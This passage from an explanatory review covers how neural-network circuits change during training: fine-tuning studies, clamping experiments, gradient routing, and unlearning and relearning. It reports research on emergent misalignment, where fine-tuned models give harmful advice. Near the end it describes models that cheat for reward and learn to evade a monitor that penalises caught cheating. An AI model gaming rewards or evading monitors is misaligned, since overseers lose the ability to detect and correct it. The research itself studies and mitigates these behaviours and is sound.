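| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In both arithmetic models, the old circuit outperformed the full original Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had improved the model's use of the circuit's heads. New searches in those two models found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original heads. The heads also kept their roles. Some pass on the position of the right object in the text, and others, called value fetchers, use that position to find the object and copy it to the output. These tests left all the MLP layers intact, so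 they don't show whether the MLPs' part in the task had changed.

Prakash and colleagues also introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and replaced some of Llama-7B's head outputs with the fine-tuned model's. Patching in the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. But the value fetchers come late in the circuit and their outputs depend on earlier heads, so part of the improvement may come from those heads. Patching in the outputs of the earlier heads that transmit position also raised accuracy substantially, which suggests that they contribute to the improvement. The method works because the models share an origin, so their corresponding heads still use compatible signals.

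Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, a study of arithmetic. They chose tasks that the original models did badly. Pythia-1.4B, for example, solved 18.3% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 300 before fine-tuning, and up to 80.5% after standard LoRA fine-tuning. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to select 5% of the model's edges. Faithfulness stayed above 80% on most tasks, and the lowest figure they reported for their five main tasks was 77.52%, for addition and subtraction before fine-tuning. High faithfulness before fine-tuning means that the circuit reproduced the model's outputs, including its many wrong answers.

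They measured how much the circuit changed with

change rate = average of (number of changes between consecutive checkpoints / number in the first circuit)

calculated separately for nodes and edges. The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes, and both kinds of change became less frequent as training went on. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rearranges connections and so creates a new circuit, whereas Prakash and colleagues had described an existing one with additions.

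The two results are less opposed than they seem. Llama-7B could already do the box task fairly well, while the arithmetic models had much more to learn. The studies also compared different things, since Prakash and colleagues tested a set of heads and did not count changes in the edges between them. Nodes are bound to look more stable than edges on this kind of measure, because a node with 20 edges in the circuit can lose 19 of them and still count as unchanged.

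The edge changes did help in choosing where to add LoRA capacity. When Wang, Hu and colleagues gave extra capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on the same addition and subtraction task reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they gave the same capacity to random layers.

### Heads behind unwanted behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

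For each copy, they averaged the difference in the residual stream between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then inserted the copy's head outputs into the original model, one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how far each moved the residual stream in the direction of that difference. Heads 18.3, 21.1 and 21.4 were among the top five of 368 in all three copies.

To test whether the top five affected behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced their outputs with the original model's while each copy wrote its answers. Another language model judged the answers.

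| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers. The top five heads clearly matter more, especially in the financial and sports models, but each percentage is based on only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

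Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads between copies. They measured S, each model's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one, and calculated

recovery = [S(donor's heads) − S(original heads)] / [S(own heads) − S(original heads)]

A value of 1 means the donor's heads have the same effect as the model's own. Average recovery ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model, so the heads are partly interchangeable. But the test used nine pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, and measured preferences between fixed answers, not what the models would write. The copies also started from identical weights, so some overlap was likely. Despite its title, the study did not measure edges or paths. It shows that similar heads contribute to the behaviour, but their signals might reach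 the output by different routes.

### Relying on an old path

As training goes on, a description of what the parts of a circuit do seems to stay accurate for longer than a list of its heads or edges. The list can become outdated at any stage, since the successor heads in Pythia-160M changed places near the end of training. Reusing a list is best supported when a model that can already do the task is lightly fine-tuned, although the main evidence is from one task in one family of models. All these results come from models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

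Retesting a known path at a later checkpoint takes only a few forward passes per prompt, far fewer than a new search. If the path has kept its effect, the model still uses it, although other paths may have joined it. If the effect has shrunk, the retest doesn't show what replaced the path. For example, testing head 15.7 in the final 1-billion-parameter Pythia model would show that it had lost most of its influence, but finding head 13.7 would require a wider search. The tests should also include inputs unlike the training data, because they would otherwise miss the switch from counting pairs to memorising.

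Comparing checkpoints can't show why a route changed. Head 13.7 may have taken over because 15.7 weakened, or 15.7 may have weakened because 13.7 had become more useful. Researchers have to alter one of the routes during training to tell which happened.

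## What happens when a path is altered while the network is still learning?

Patching a trained network shows what a path does while the weights stay fixed. If a researcher keeps the path altered while training continues, the weights adjust to the alteration, and other paths may learn to perform the altered path's function.

Let w be the weights when the researcher alters the path, w′ the weights after further training with the alteration in place, and Y the measured behaviour. The long-run change has two parts:

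Y(altered, w′) − Y(intact, w) = [Y(altered, w) − Y(intact, w)] + [Y(altered, w′) − Y(altered, w)]

The first bracket is the fixed-weight effect, which patching measures, and the second is the adaptation term. Some of the adaptation may be learning that would have happened anyway, so a careful experimenter also trains an unaltered copy for the same length of time.

Suppose two heads add a and b to the logit difference, and training minimises the loss ½(4 − a − b)². Training ends with a = 3.8 and b = 0.2, where the error is zero and neither head changes further. If a researcher then cuts the first head, the logit difference falls to 0.2, a fixed-weight effect of −3.8. But if training continues with that head still cut, the second head compensates. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the remaining error, so b rises to 2.1, then 3.05, and reaches 3.996 after ten steps. The adaptation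 term is +3.796, which leaves a long-run change of only −0.004.

Self-repair also compensates for a missing head, but it happens within one forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged. Adaptation needs training that still rewards the behaviour. Without such training, b would stay at 0.2.

### Clamping activations during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, altered a transformer throughout its training. The model had two attention layers of eight heads each, no MLPs, and trained in about seven minutes on a laptop. Each sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another image of one of the two characters, which the model had to label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could not memorise them. For a while it guessed between the two labels and was right 50%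 of the time. Then induction heads formed, the loss fell suddenly, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

In the network Singh and colleagues trained, removing even the strongest second-layer head, head 3, after training lowered accuracy by only about 1%. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, while weaker heads did less well alone. But when they switched off all but one second-layer head from the start of training, the network learned the task almost perfectly whichever head they kept, though it took longer. A weak head's score in the finished network therefore understated what that head could learn to do, and the extra heads mainly made learning faster.

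To find out why the loss fell so suddenly, researchers clamped parts of the computation, holding them at ideal values from the start of training while the rest of the network learned. These runs used only one second-layer head. In one run, they fixed this head's attention entirely on the correct label, so the network only had to learn to copy that label.

| What they clamped | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
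|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smoothly |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Fairly smoothly |

They concluded that the circuit has three parts: the first layer passes on the previous token, the second-layer head matches the query image to the right example, and the same head copies the label. The sudden fall comes from learning these parts together. In a simplified version of their mathematical model, the output is a × b × c, the target is 1, and all three numbers start at 0.1. Gradient descent increases a in proportion to (1 − abc) × bc, which is about 0.01. Clamping b and c at 1 raises this to 1 − 0.1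 = 0.9, about 90 times as much. While all three parts are weak, none of them can improve quickly.

Clamping also explained why some datasets delayed the fall. Adding characters slowed only matching, and adding labels slowed only copying.

Measurements at checkpoints would have missed that the copying part was learned smoothly. When Singh and colleagues inserted perfect matching into each checkpoint of an ordinary run, copying also seemed to appear suddenly, presumably because it gets little training signal until matching begins to work. Each step of clamped training takes about three times as much computation as the same measurement at a checkpoint, but the clamped networks needed fewer steps. Clamping also requires knowing the circuit well enough to supply the ideal values. Reusing weights from a finished network is a poor substitute. First-layer weights sped up learning much more when they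 came from a network with the same random starting point, because each network uses its own directions in the residual stream to pass information between layers.

### Strategies that compete and cooperate

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* by training a similar network on a task it could solve in two ways. Each character now kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either look the label up in the sequence or remember it. To see which it did, they swapped the two labels in the sequence. Early in training, the network gave the swapped label. Later it gave the label it remembered, which it could do only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence.

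The second layer barely changed during this switch. The first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. Freezing the first layer at a checkpoint stopped the behaviour from changing any further. Replacing the second layer in earlier checkpoints with its final version made little difference, except during the initial plateau.

The two strategies therefore compete for the first layer but share the second, and this sharing can help the network learn to look labels up. When trained on data that it could solve only by looking labels up, the network stalled for a long time. It learned quickly when its second layer and output weights were taken from the finished network, which relied on memory. Weights from a network trained only to use memory also worked, but only when they came from the middle of its training. Once the memory strategy had fully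 formed, the look-up strategy did not emerge, even on data that allowed both.

The network kept using the look-up strategy when one of the example images was made identical to the query image, which makes matching easier. The same change worked in a 12-layer model.

### Suppressing a circuit in language models

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed the incentive to form induction heads in a model with 1 billion parameters. They left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the text, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. At step 5,000, the model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for one trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random. Only one of its 128 heads ever became a strong induction head,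 compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

Earlier researchers had suggested that the sudden arrival of induction heads gives models a broader ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues tested this on 34 tasks in which the model cannot simply copy the continuation of an earlier passage, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries and their capitals. The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When none of the examples contained the right answer, the altered model scored higher, 22.1% against 15.1%. The broader ability therefore doesn't depend on the usual burst of induction heads, although the two appear together in ordinary training. It may still need some induction, because the altered model kept a little. The alteration also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text and lowered its score on three sentence-level tasks from 39.2%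 to 9.4% in the standard test.

Other paths don't always make up for a suppressed one. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes how some attention heads in BERT, an older language model, learn to focus on a word's grammatical neighbours. When suppression of this pattern continued after an alternative strategy began, it damaged performance and kept the pattern from forming in the long term. The effect of an alteration can therefore depend on when it ends.

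### Training a chosen causal structure

Interchange intervention training, introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), uses patching as part of the training objective. The researcher writes a simple causal model of the task and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. Training then rewards the network for responding to a patch as the causal model would.

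For example, suppose the task is to add three numbers, and the causal model first computes S, the sum of the first two. One input is (1, 2, 4) and another is (3, 5, 6). The researcher runs the network on the first input, but sets the units assigned to S to the activations they have on the second. In the causal model, S becomes 8 and the answer becomes 8 + 4 = 12. If the network gives a different answer, the training step changes the weights to bring its output closer to 12. The network also learns from ordinary examples.

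*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that a loss of zero on these patches guarantees that the causal model is a valid abstraction of the network, and that results can depend on which parts of the network the variables are assigned to. The guarantee covers these patches but not every ablation, and later training without this objective could undo the structure. The method also requires extra forward passes, and somebody has to write the causal model, which is easier for arithmetic than for most of what language models do. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) applies the method to tasks such as reversing and unscrambling words, where a researcher can state the relevant variables.

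### Gradient routing

Gradient routing needs no causal model. The researcher decides only which part of the network should learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, put a weight α on each edge in the backward pass:

gradient(v) = Σᵤ α(v→u) × gradient(u) × ∂u/∂v

where the sum covers every node u that receives v's output. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting α to 0 on an edge blocks the learning signal on every path through that edge, for that example only. The forward pass stays the same, so the network can still use all its paths to make a prediction.

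Cloud and colleagues trained a small model so that they could later remove specific knowledge from it. They added extra neurons, routed the learning from children's stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more of the knowledge than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. However, the model also got worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data they routed.

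They suggest that "absorption" lets routing work even when some labels are missing. Labelled stories build useful features in the extra neurons. Unlabelled stories about forests then activate the same features, so the prediction error is smaller and the rest of the network has less to learn. Similarly, in the example with two heads, b stays small as long as a performs the task.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unlabelled data leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its ability in Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the removal the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In models of 8 to 64 million parameters, leakage fell as size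 increased. In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, confining biology to removable parts carried a penalty equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own small module, so that a developer could switch different subjects on for different users. In an 800-million-parameter model, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always updated that subject's module, but updated the shared parameters only half the time. The model performed about as well as five separate models trained on filtered data, and used a fifth of the training compute. To measure what remained after removing a module, they calculated how much ordinary training would give the same loss on that subject. With only half the data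 labelled, the figure was 60% for their method and 85% for filtering. Much of the capability therefore remained even with their method, partly because general text teaches much of the language that specialised text uses.

Two studies from October 2026 extend the method. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) aims to relocate knowledge a model already has. Its models contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and use a few of them for each token. Hazardous text updates only the removable experts and the routers that choose between experts, while general text is processed without the removable experts. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts should then decay. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied models that learn to cheat for reward under a monitor that misses some kinds of cheating. Penalising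 the cheating the monitor caught taught the models to cheat in ways it missed. Routing the caught cases to a removable module, then deleting it, reduced cheating of every kind, in some experiments to almost nothing.

### Does the behaviour come back?

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested relearning in models that label the names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, pruned the top half, and retrained the model on the same task. In DistilBERT, a small language model, pruning reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the data raised it to 0.915. The fixed-weight effect was −0.903, the adaptation term was +0.881, and the total change was −0.022.

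The ability had moved partly to earlier layers, often to neurons that had responded to similar words before the pruning. The test made relearning easier, because the retraining data taught exactly the ability that the pruning had removed. In another model, DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the chosen ones, so the ranking did not reliably find the neurons that mattered most. But the DistilBERT result is clear evidence that a model can depend heavily on some neurons and still learn to perform the task without them.

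Shilov and colleagues compared relearning after different kinds of removal. They fine-tuned each version of their Wikipedia model on a half-biology mixture until the model performed as well on biology as one trained on all the data.

| How they removed biology | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
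| Gradient routing | 350 | 92 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |

RMU seems to have left most of the knowledge in the weights, where a little training could restore it. The routed model needed as much training to relearn it as a model that had never seen biology or related articles, which is good evidence that deleting its biology parameters removed the knowledge. Its slightly worse general performance may explain part of its resistance to relearning, since an equally undertrained model trained without biology articles relearned at a similar rate in the later stages.

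All four models eventually relearned biology, so anyone who claims that removal is robust has to say how much further training it withstood. Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens per subject and expect that more tokens would restore some of the ability, even in models trained on filtered data. They also don't know whether the instruction tuning that developers normally apply before release would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.
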